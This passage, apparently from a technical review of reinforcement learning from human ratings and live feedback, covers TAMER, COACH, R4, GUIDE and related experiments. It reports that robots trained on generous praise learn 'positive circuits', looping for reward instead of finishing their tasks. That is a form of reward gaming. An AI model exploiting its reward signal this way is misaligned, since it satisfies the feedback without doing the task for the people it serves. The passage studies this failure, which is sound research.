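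4. Training changes the reward model to make the rater's actual choices more likely. The quantity it minimises, the cross-entropy loss, is the sum over all clips of −log P(class the rater chose).

Suppose the boundaries are 0.4 and 0.7, k = 10, and the rater called a clip "ok". A predicted return of 0.69 is already in the right class, but "ok" has a probability of only 48 percent and the loss is 0.73. At 0.55, the middle of the class, the probability is 57 percent and the loss is 0.56. Training therefore pulls the prediction towards the middle, even if the clip really was almost good. In the outer classes, training instead pushes predictions for "bad" clips towards 0 and for "good" clips towards 1, because the R² terms cancel when the algorithm computes the probabilities.

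Kharyal and colleagues object that two clips in the same class can differ in quality, and the rater's true reward function may give neither clip the value where the loss is lowest. They prove that the true reward function can therefore fail to minimise the loss, even if the rater never makes a mistake.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the loss treats the classes as independent labels and ignores their order. That criticism is only partly right, because the boundaries put the classes in order. In the example, for a clip rated "good", predicting a return in the middle of "bad" gives a loss of 4.6, while predicting one in the middle of "ok" gives 1.5. The paper tries regression on the ratings as an alternative. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the reward model but also uses the rated clips to train the policy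 directly, pushing it further from low-rated clips than from high-rated ones.

The best number of rating classes depends on the task. In simulations with error-free ratings, White and colleagues found that more classes helped a two-legged walker, which did better with five or six classes than with comparisons. A four-legged robot did better with two or three classes than with comparisons, but adding more made its performance worse. When one of the researchers rated clips of a simulated runner by hand, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. This is weak evidence for any particular scale, because there was only one rater and three runs for each number of classes.

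In the study with non-experts, 20 participants each spent 30 minutes rating one- to two-second clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. In the two tasks with a known reward, ratings led to similar or better performance. Participants found comparisons more demanding but liked the two methods equally.

However, the participants could rate behaviours only as good or bad, so the study tests binary ratings against comparisons and does not test a longer scale. Ratings show the clearest advantage when White and colleagues look only at the three most successful of the seven participants in each task. They made this selection after seeing that one participant's ratings had produced a very poor policy, so the result is weak evidence about the average user.

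The classes of clips also become unequal in size as the robot improves. Once most clips are rated good, the learner can no longer tell from the ratings which of those clips are better.

### Matching ranks instead of boundaries

Ranked Return Regression (R4), a method from Kharyal and colleagues, infers a reward function without using boundaries between classes. At each training step, it draws one trajectory from every class, predicts each trajectory's return and ranks the trajectories by predicted return, starting at 0 for the lowest. The loss is the average squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its class number.

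Suppose three trajectories come from classes 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted returns have ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²)/3 = 2/3

Training then raises the predicted return of the first trajectory and lowers that of the third. The loss is zero when the two predicted returns are in the right order, regardless of the gap between them.

Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so a small change in the reward model usually leaves the loss unchanged, which gives no indication of how to adjust the model. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

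The paper proves that the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. The proof assumes that the rater sorts trajectories by return without error, that the reward model can represent her reward function, and that the soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks. A second version allows errors in the soft ranks of up to 0.45 with three classes and 0.31 with ten. The soft ranks in the example above are off by as much as 0.7, so the guarantee requires less smoothing than the example uses.

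Under the theorem, many reward functions remain possible, and no method can narrow them down further without an extra assumption. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a good one.

Kharyal and colleagues also show that when ratings are noisy, the expected loss for any one trajectory is lowest when its rank equals its average rating. Random errors therefore do little harm as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. In a simulated balancing task, R4 with 80 percent of ratings off by one class did about as well as White and colleagues' method with 10 percent off by one class. Raters who systematically reverse the order would still mislead R4.

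R4 also lets the rater change the classes during training. Early on, when almost everything the robot does is poor, she can use several classes to separate bad behaviour from very bad behaviour. Later, she can merge these into one low class and add new ones at the top. In the simulated walking task, the rater began with 16 classes and had 10 after the first 40 ratings.

In tests with a fixed set of simulated ratings, R4 reached higher average returns than the older rating method in all three tasks, for example 3,638 against 1,746 for a simulated runner. With only five training runs per method, the differences in final return were not clearly significant in any task. The paper reports p < 0.03 for at least one of final return and learning speed in every task, but its appendix gives 0.040 and 0.053 for Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target.

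Kharyal and colleagues then collected simulated feedback during training and compared R4 with the older rating method and three comparison methods on six tasks. R4 had the highest average return in five. The largest gap was in teaching a humanoid to stand, where R4 scored 537 and no other method scored more than 30. Some of the reported significance is doubtful. In the walking task, R4 scored 737 and the best comparison method scored 627, with a reported p-value of 0.005, which is far too small for five runs with a standard deviation of nearly 200. The simulated rater also sorted clips into as many as 17 classes without error, which a person could hardly do, so these results don't show that R4 would beat comparison methods if people gave the feedback.

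The human study supports a narrower conclusion. Eight people watched clips of Reacher, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They chose their own number of classes, between 4 and 12, and the researchers trained both rating methods on 100 ratings from each person for each task. On Reacher, where values closer to zero are better, R4 averaged −27.7 and the other method −44.6. On the hopper, R4 averaged 1,410 and the other method 724. Both differences were significant (p < 0.006). Participants who filled in a questionnaire rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

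R4 therefore used these people's ratings better than the older method did, but nobody in the study gave comparisons. Some participants put only one clip in a class. Because R4 draws one clip from every class at each step, that clip appears in every draw, and a mistake in its rating carries far more weight than a mistake in a class with many clips.

### Measuring the strength of a preference

The slider of Wilde and colleagues, which records how strongly a person prefers one of two trajectories, provides another way to infer weights from numbers. In the model, the ideal position is

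slider = (reward of first − reward of second)/s

where s is the difference at which she pushes the slider all the way to 1 or −1. Larger differences also give 1 or −1.

In the cup example, the three trips are worth 8 (A), 3 (B) and 4 (C). If s = 4, the owner puts the slider at 0.25 when she compares C with B, and at 1 when she compares A with either of the others. Simply choosing C over B would imply only that −0.5w₁ − w₂ > 0, whereas the slider gives the equation −0.5w₁ − w₂ = 0.25s. The robot does not know s, so it has to estimate s along with the weights.

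Since people don't place a slider exactly, the model adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to the predicted position and rounds the result to the nearest step on the slider. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights and s. After each answer, it raises the probability of values that predict a position close to the person's choice.

Wilde and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation with ten features and σ = 0.1. They measured alignment, which is 1 when the inferred weights have the same proportions as the true ones. After 20 well-chosen questions, alignment was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a choice that included an "about equal" option. With random questions, the figures were 0.75 and 0.64.

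The researchers then asked 18 people, and later another 14, to teach a robot the simple task of serving a drink. After ten questions, weights learned from the slider predicted further slider answers better than weights learned from choices. But people did not rate the robot's final movement significantly higher when it was learned from the slider, and they found the slider slightly harder to use. Pilot trials had suggested an error of σ = 0.35, more than three times the value in the simulation, and the researchers acknowledge that their model of how people use the slider may be inaccurate.

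### Return or regret?

All these methods assume that people judge a trajectory by its return. Knox and colleagues question this assumption for comparisons of short segments in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They propose that people judge by regret, the return a robot gives up by not making the best possible moves. For a segment in a task without chance events or discounting,

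regret = V*(start) − (return + V*(end))

where V* is the best return the robot could still get from a state.

Suppose the arm loses 1 point for every move it makes until it presses the button, and it starts five moves away, so V*(start) = −5. In one segment it makes two moves towards the button and ends three moves away. Its return is −2 and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another segment it makes two moves in the wrong direction and ends seven moves away. The return is again −2, but the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A Bradley-Terry model based on return predicts an even split between the two segments. A model based on regret predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the first, which seems much more plausible.

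In tests with real people's choices, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described preferences better than the return model and led to better learned reward functions. They note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that regret can also identify the reward function in cases where return cannot. Both papers study comparisons, so they do not establish what people measure when they give scores, but scores could also reflect either return or regret. A rater who gives 8 to any competent approach, whether the arm starts near the button or far from it, is scoring something closer to regret than to return.

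If the learner treats such judgements as returns, it infers the wrong reward function. In the example, it would infer a reward of 0 for a move towards the button and −2 for a move away, although the true reward for both is −1. These inferred rewards are the advantages of the moves under the best policy, and they still lead the arm to the button while it stays where it is. If somebody moves the button, the inferred rewards still favour its old position, whereas the true reward leads the arm to the new one.

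## Can a robot simply maximise the scores it is given?

A rater can also score a robot while it moves. The simplest way to use this feedback is to treat each score as the reward for the latest action and let ordinary reinforcement learning maximise the return. Cobot and Sophie learned in roughly this way. But their designers, like nearly everyone else who trained agents on human feedback, made them discount future rewards more heavily than usual. Knox and Stone found discount factors of 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie and 0.9 for two later systems. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13 percent of its value. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they attribute it to the large amount of praise that people give.

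### Raters praise more than they criticise

Knox and Stone looked again at two earlier studies in which 46 people had taught simulated agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in mountain car. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Forty-five of the 46 people gave more positive than negative feedback, and the other gave equal amounts. Good performance does not explain this, because eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines a game still gave more praise than criticism. Sophie's teachers had shown the same tendency, which is known as positivity bias. Metz and colleagues call it asymmetry bias.

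*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), a small pilot study, suggests that the bias extends to physical robots. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Each person saw the robot with a cute face and with a plain one, and half of the attempts failed. The ratio of positive to negative key presses averaged 2.65 for the cute face and 1.71 for the plain one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.061). A failed attempt can contain good moves, so some of the praise may have been deserved.

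All these people gave feedback that was either positive or negative. A scale from 0 to 10 makes the problem worse if the robot uses the scores directly as rewards, because even a terrible move that scores 1 then gets a positive reward.

### Why praise can stop a robot from finishing

Many tasks are episodic, which means that they end when the robot reaches a goal, and no further reward follows. Suppose a robot is three moves from its goal and expects a reward of 1 for each move. It could also drive in a circle for an expected 0.5 per move, because the rater praises some of the moves along the way. The two options are worth

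finishing: 1 + γ + γ²

circling: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Finishing | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 50 |
| 1 | 3 | infinite |

Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the move that reaches the goal would have to earn about 49 points to make finishing as good as circling, and at γ = 1, no finite reward is enough.

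The arm that rocks back and forth beside the button has the same problem, but its programmer can fix it with a penalty for moving away. A rater would have to make sure that no loop earns more praise than criticism, which Knox and Stone suspect would feel very unnatural.

Suppose a generous rater adds a constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. If a run ends after T moves, it adds c·(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which grows with T, so slow policies gain more than fast ones.

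An engineer could instead subtract enough from every score to make all rewards negative. The robot would then try to end the task as soon as possible, which it could do by crashing. Knox and Stone reject this solution because it works only if every ending is a success.

### Two experiments with far-sighted learners

In the first experiment, Knox and Stone fitted a separate model to the recorded feedback of each of the 19 mountain car raters. They then set a learning algorithm to maximise the predicted feedback over 4,000 runs at each of 15 discount factors. Each run stopped after 400 moves if the car had not reached the top.

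At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top within the limit by the end of training. At γ = 0.99, the same was true of 18 of the 19. Yet the algorithm had maximised the feedback, and every model predicted more total feedback per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched the cars trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each kept repeating roughly the same loop.

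These raters had taught an agent with γ = 0 and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one, so in the second experiment people taught robots live. Online workers trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key for reward and another for punishment, and faster pressing meant stronger feedback. The researchers randomly assigned each person a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after the robot reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

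Success fell as the discount factor rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the water five times at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) than at γ = 0. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, but each group had only seven to ten people. Within each group, the robots that never reached the water received more praise relative to criticism than any robot that did.

People partly adapted their feedback to their robots. At γ = 0, everyone gave more praise than criticism, while at 0.99 and above most people did the opposite. One person with a γ = 0.9 robot reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, after training, the feedback models of 35 of the 42 participants (83 percent) contained at least one positive circuit, though the paper's preview of its results gives 86.6 percent. Half of the people who mostly criticised had still created one.

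According to the 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the central theoretical contribution of work on human feedback is recognising that such feedback is not a reward in the usual sense.

### How TAMER learns from delayed feedback

TAMER, the 2009 algorithm by Knox and Stone, avoids adding up future scores by setting γ to 0. It works as follows.

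1. The robot acts and records each state, the action it took, and when the action began and ended.
2. The rater gives feedback. It comes late, because people need time to see what happened and react, so TAMER divides it among recent actions. An action's share is the probability that the rater was reacting to something that happened during that action.
3. For each action, the algorithm adds up the shares from all the feedback. The total becomes the action's label.
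4. Regression adjusts a model, Ĥ(s, a), to bring its prediction for that state and action closer to the label.
5. In each new state, the robot takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

The shares depend on an assumed probability distribution of delays, f:

share = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = (feedback time − action's end) to x = (feedback time − action's start)

In the maze, a move took about 0.8 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that all reaction delays between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds were equally likely. If the rater presses the reward key 0.25 seconds after a new move begins, she is reacting to something that happened between 0.15 seconds before the move began and 0.1 seconds after. The previous move therefore gets 0.15/0.25 = 60 percent of the point, and the new move gets 40 percent. If the model predicted 0 for the previous move and learns with a step size of 0.2, its prediction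 for that move rises to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Pressing the key twice makes the labels larger, so faster pressing gives stronger feedback.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) also describes a version that applies the shares to the predictions instead. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the previous move and 1 for the new one. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. If the rater gives 1, the error is 0.3, and the algorithm corrects both predictions in proportion to their shares.

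TAMER can work with generous raters as long as the best action in each state gets the highest score. But praise for bad actions can still keep it from trying better ones. If the model starts by predicting 0 for every action, it will predict a higher score for an action that has earned any praise than for all the untried ones.

Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for this in a small simulated world. When two thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never achieved a return above −18. Their version randomly turns some praise into criticism if the rater has often praised bad moves. It achieved higher returns, though they stayed below zero in all ten runs. But it needs a task reward to recognise the bad moves, and a robot with such a reward could learn from it directly.

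### What short-sightedness costs

With γ = 0, the robot learns what to do in each situation but not the goal of the task. Suppose a rater praises the arm only when it presses the button. Q-learning would gradually spread the value of the press back to the moves that lead to it. TAMER would learn that pressing is good once the gripper is above the button, but it would not learn to prefer moving forward over moving left before that, so the rater has to teach every step.

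Poole and Lee report that TAMER learned faster at first than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but that the standard algorithm eventually performed better. They attribute some of TAMER's difficulties in harder tasks to its short-sightedness.

VI-TAMER combines TAMER's feedback model with far-sighted planning. Knox and Stone had presented it in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), and the maze robots used it. It keeps the first four steps of TAMER but chooses actions by value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates the value of every state:

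V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γ·V(s′)

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, so the algorithm has to know the effect of every action. In the maze, it updated all 30 states about 40 times between moves. This kept the robot's plan close to the best possible for the current feedback model, so the failures at high discount factors came from what the robots were maximising, not from poor planning.

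### Turning the goal into a new start

Knox and Stone solve this by making the task continuing. When the robot reaches the goal, it goes back to the start, and the rewards it earns afterwards count towards the same return. Reaching the goal therefore no longer ends the robot's rewards. At γ = 0.99, a circle that earns 0.5 per move still has a return of 50, but a route to the goal that averages 0.8 per move has a return of 80 if the robot repeats it forever. Generous ratings also do less harm, because they no longer favour slow policies.

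The researchers repeated the maze experiment in this form, with 107 participants after exclusions. Success was now similar at all discount factors below 1, and full success was most common at 0.99. Robots that received more praise relative to criticism were no longer more likely to fail.

Two further tests showed what far-sighted robots had gained. Both used only robots that had learned to reach the water reliably.

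- The researchers started each robot from ten squares off the best route. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. Robots trained with lower discount factors succeeded less often.
- They then blocked the best route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower discount factors.

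These results suggest that far-sighted robots had learned something about the goal itself. The first test is less conclusive, because robots with different discount factors may not have visited the ten squares equally often during training.

### Where the remedy stops working

A robot with a camera and seven joints has far too many possible states to update them all between moves, so practical algorithms mostly update states near the robot's current one. Knox and Stone tested how this affects learning, using a version of VI-TAMER that plans by simulating up to 40 moves ahead from the robot's current state. In the continuing maze, half of these robots needed at least 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for robots that updated every state. They were also much less likely to reach it ten times (p = 0.0001).

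Knox and Stone suspect that positivity bias is again responsible. All values start at zero, and praise raises the values of states near the robot. Unexplored states stay at zero, so the robot keeps returning to familiar states with higher values. It never makes the moves near the goal, so the rater can't praise them.

Another experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. Falling in ended the run in the episodic version and sent the robot back to the start in the continuing one. VI-TAMER with full updates still did best in the continuing version, but in the episodic version, robots that planned only from their current position reached the water ten times more often than robots that updated every state (p = 0.04). The researchers' explanation is that weaker planners were less likely to find the positive circuits, so a robot given the wrong objective can do better at the task if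 it maximises that objective less well.

For current applications, Knox and Stone therefore recommend short-sighted learning. They leave far-sighted learning in large tasks as an open problem and suggest that higher starting values might encourage the robot to explore. But too much exploration would tire the rater and make the robot seem to ignore her.

In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019), the rater first steers the robot to the goal once, and inverse reinforcement learning uses this demonstration to set the feedback model's starting values. In a similar 30-square maze, robots with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 then learned the best route in three or four runs, compared with five to eight without the demonstration.

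But one of the researchers did all the training, and most of the feedback was negative (61 to 72 percent with the demonstration and 75 to 82 percent without it). The experiment shows that a demonstration can speed up learning, but hardly tests whether one helps when a rater gives too much praise.

### From Deep TAMER to live scores as added reward

The original TAMER typically predicts feedback with a weighted sum of features, which is too simple for learning from raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used a neural network instead and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Two changes let the network learn from about 1,000 pieces of feedback. First, part of the network learned in advance, without human feedback, to compress two screen images from 51,200 numbers to 100. Second, the algorithm stored all the feedback and trained the network on it repeatedly.

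Deep TAMER also handles delays differently, comparing the rater's score with the prediction for each recent action separately and weighting each squared error by that action's share. For Bowling, Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. At about 20 frames a second, one score therefore applies to roughly 76 frames. A distribution that favoured shorter delays worked less well, probably because raters waited to see how many pins fell, which took two to four seconds. The right assumption about delay thus depends on what raters wait to see as well as how fast they react.

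Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a Deep TAMER agent to play Bowling. All nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. The original TAMER learned no useful policy in the same time. However, Bowling suits a short-sighted learner because each throw's result appears within seconds. Poole and Lee note that Deep TAMER struggled in more complex three-dimensional environments. They also describe DQN-TAMER (2018), which combines Deep TAMER's predictions with values learned from a task reward, but its results come from simulated feedback.

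More recent work has returned to using live scores as rewards, alongside a task reward. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the rater moves a mouse over a window to give a continuous score between −1 and 1. The algorithm adds this score to the task reward and learns with γ = 0.99. It shifts all scores back by a fixed delay (two seconds for bowling, one second for two maze games) instead of dividing each score among recent actions. A second neural network learns to predict the scores so that training can continue after the rater leaves.

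Fifty people trained agents for ten minutes on each game, and the agents then trained for another ten minutes on predicted scores. In the maze games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch a fleeing opponent, GUIDE's average success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an improved Deep TAMER. In bowling, the methods performed about equally well. GUIDE also learned from the task reward, while the Deep TAMER version learned from human feedback alone, which may explain part of GUIDE's advantage.

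GUIDE does not show that a far-sighted robot can safely maximise human scores alone. In the maze games, the task reward deducts 1 point for every step, which cancels out even the highest possible score, so no loop can earn a positive total while the rater is scoring. The bowling game cannot loop endlessly because it always ends after ten rolls.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reuses the scores from the GUIDE study but converts them into comparisons between moments a few seconds apart, because raters' standards shift over time. The conversion removes positivity bias, but it also removes the absolute level of the scores. In an episodic task, that level determines whether the robot gets more reward by circling than by finishing, so the designer still has to set it another way, such as with a fixed penalty for every move.

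## Do people score the action or the improvement?

A rater's standards may shift because the robot gets better. A slow, roundabout approach to the button may please her if the arm has been knocking things over, but disappoint her if it pressed the button directly a minute ago. Researchers call feedback policy-dependent when the score for an action changes with how well the robot has been behaving. TAMER fits one prediction to each state and action, which makes sense only if the rater's scores for that action stay roughly the same as the robot improves.

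MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog made a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, the person gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats.

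The dog made three preprogrammed runs. The first two matched its reputation, and the third always followed the alright route. Everybody therefore scored the same first step of the third run, and only the dog's past differed.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01), and the other groups did not differ significantly from one another. Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as training goes on, but that could be because they get tired. Tiredness does not explain why one group praised the same step that another group punished.

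Still, this result comes from one step in one small task, and the researchers had told people how good the dog was supposed to be. The dog also ignored the scores, so the experiment can't show how feedback changes as a robot learns from it. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points. After bad behaviour, the mean score was far below the median, so some people gave the step very low scores even though it was an improvement.

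### Why the advantage fits, and where it doesn't

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which is an action's value minus the average value of actions under the robot's current policy. Suppose a state has three actions with values of 0, 5 and 10. If the robot almost always picks the worst action, the average is close to 0, and the middle action has an advantage of about 5. Once the robot almost always picks the best action, the average is close to 10, and the middle action has an advantage of about −5.

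| Robot's usual choice | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (0) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Middle (5) | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Best (10) | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A rater who scored the advantage would praise the middle action at first and punish it later, which would improve the robot's behaviour in stages. She would praise a large improvement more than a small one, and she would stop praising the best action once the robot had adopted it. Animal trainers deliberately use all three strategies.

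The dog experiment only partly supports this account. An alright dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of about zero, and a good dog that switches to that route has a negative advantage, yet people punished the alright dog at least as harshly. Perhaps they also held the dogs to a fixed standard, which the route failed to meet no matter how often a dog had taken it.

### How COACH learns

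Many reinforcement learning algorithms have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic's estimate is, on average, the advantage. COACH drops the critic and uses the rater's feedback instead. After each action, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, as follows:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

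Here f is the feedback, α is the step size, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Moving θ along the gradient, ∇π, makes that action more likely. Dividing by π stops the algorithm from favouring an action just because the robot tries it often.

In the simplest case, an arm can only go forward or down, and a single θ sets the probability of going forward to 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). For a forward move, the last factor in the formula is 1 minus that probability. At θ = 0, the arm goes forward half the time. With α = 1, a rating of 1 for a forward move raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62 percent. The same rating for a second forward move raises the probability to 71 percent. If the rater then says nothing, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

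MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. Feedback equal to the action value also works, because it differs from the advantage by a number that depends only on the state, and subtracting that number doesn't change the average update. Either way, the rater would need to know the robot's policy exactly, but in practice she has to estimate it by watching.

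A robot that makes thirty decisions a second can't wait for a score on each one, so the real-time version of COACH adds an eligibility trace, e, a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λ·e + ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α·f·e

The number λ sets how quickly the weight given to past actions decays. If each action lasts 33 milliseconds and λ = 0.95, an action from one second ago counts about a fifth as much as the latest one. With λ = 0.9999, an action from a minute ago still counts more than 80 percent as much. The algorithm keeps several traces, and the rater can choose which one her feedback applies to.

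People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. TAMER spreads a score over the actions in such a window, whereas COACH shifts all feedback back by a fixed number of steps and uses an eligibility trace to apply it to still earlier actions.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to drive forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of −1, 1 or 4. The −1 and 1 applied to the last second or so of behaviour, and the 4 applied to a much longer stretch. The algorithm shifted all feedback back by six steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

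The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

- following a pink ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one
- driving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder.

For the last task, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training and first taught the robot to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a 4 to reinforce everything it had done on the way. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

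With TAMER, the robot learned the first three behaviours but neither of the two that combined simpler skills. It also tended to forget what it had learned earlier. To show why, the researchers built a test case in which they taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

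This happens because TAMER treats each score as a sample of a fixed quantity. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If staying then receives a single reward of 1, the algorithm lowers its prediction for staying. Moving the prediction 60 percent of the way to 1 gives 2.6, which is below the 3 for moving forward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. A rater who gives less praise as the robot improves therefore does no harm to COACH, but can make TAMER unlearn good behaviour.

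The study shows that COACH can work on a robot with noisy images. It is weak evidence that COACH suits ordinary users better than TAMER does, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH was designed for. The comparison is also qualitative, with no success rates over repeated trials.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. Their agents learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. To get more out of each response, Deep COACH stores it with the moves that led up to it and trains on it repeatedly. A correction accounts for changes in how likely the robot is to make the stored moves, but the stored feedback stays the same. This fits poorly with COACH's premise that feedback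 depends on the robot's current behaviour. If the rater praised the middle action while the robot was still choosing the worst one, that praise keeps pushing the robot towards the middle action after it has learned the best one.

### What if raters score something else?

COACH's guarantee depends on what the feedback measures. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined three kinds of feedback a rater might give: the immediate reward for each move, the advantage, or a score of 1 if the move matches the policy she has in mind and 0 if it doesn't.

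They found that COACH can learn the wrong policy because it leaves out the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when the task's γ is 0.5 and left is worth only 9. Their abstract extends the criticism to all three kinds of feedback, but their argument covers only immediate rewards and verdicts. They accept the original proof for advantage feedback.

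The proposed remedy, E-COACH, multiplies each piece of feedback by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the run began, and lets the trace accumulate without fading. Shah, Halpern and colleagues prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback:

- With immediate rewards, every score also counts towards the moves that came before it. The average update is then the same as in REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that increases the expected return.
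- With advantages, the scores for later moves average zero under the current policy, so only the score for the move itself matters on average.
- With verdicts, the rater's target policy earns 1 on every move, and no other policy can earn more.

The argument about verdicts holds only if the task never ends. If reaching the goal ends the run and γ = 0.9, a robot three moves away earns 2.71 by going straight there, but 5.26 by stepping forward and back forever. This positive circuit exists even though the rater never praises a wrong move. E-COACH still did well under all three kinds of feedback in ten runs on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. The proofs assume perfectly consistent feedback and the tests used it, so neither shows how E-COACH would perform with human raters.

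### Do people reward to motivate or to inform?

A dog owner who gives her dog a biscuit may expect it to repeat whatever earns biscuits, or to understand that it did the right thing. The difference matters for robots because Q-learning suits raters who use feedback as an incentive but can fail with raters who use it to tell the robot that it did the right thing.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues found a way to tell these apart. A positive circuit traps a learner that maximises reward but does no harm to one that treats each reward as "correct" and each punishment as "incorrect". So if teachers think of feedback as an incentive, they should avoid such circuits, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues reported the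 two original experiments again and added several more.

All of the experiments used a garden of nine tiles. A virtual dog had to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house, without stepping on the four tiles at the bottom right. In the first experiment, 39 people each scored 24 single steps, one for every possible move and each by a different dog. The scale ran from −1 for a mild shock to 1 for treats.

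Thirty-six of the 39 participants created at least one positive circuit. One loop led along the path, down through the garden and back to the start, and earned an average of 1.20 points per round. Under the message view, four of its moves deserved praise, including the step out of the garden, and two deserved punishment. The researchers checked these results against people's views of what dogs want. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four words of praise.

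These circuits arose because people judged each move separately. They did not require scores to be positive overall, since the average over all moves was −0.03. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the message view predicts. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, which neither view had predicted. A repeat with 80 people gave similar results whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only words.

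### Praise fades but does not disappear

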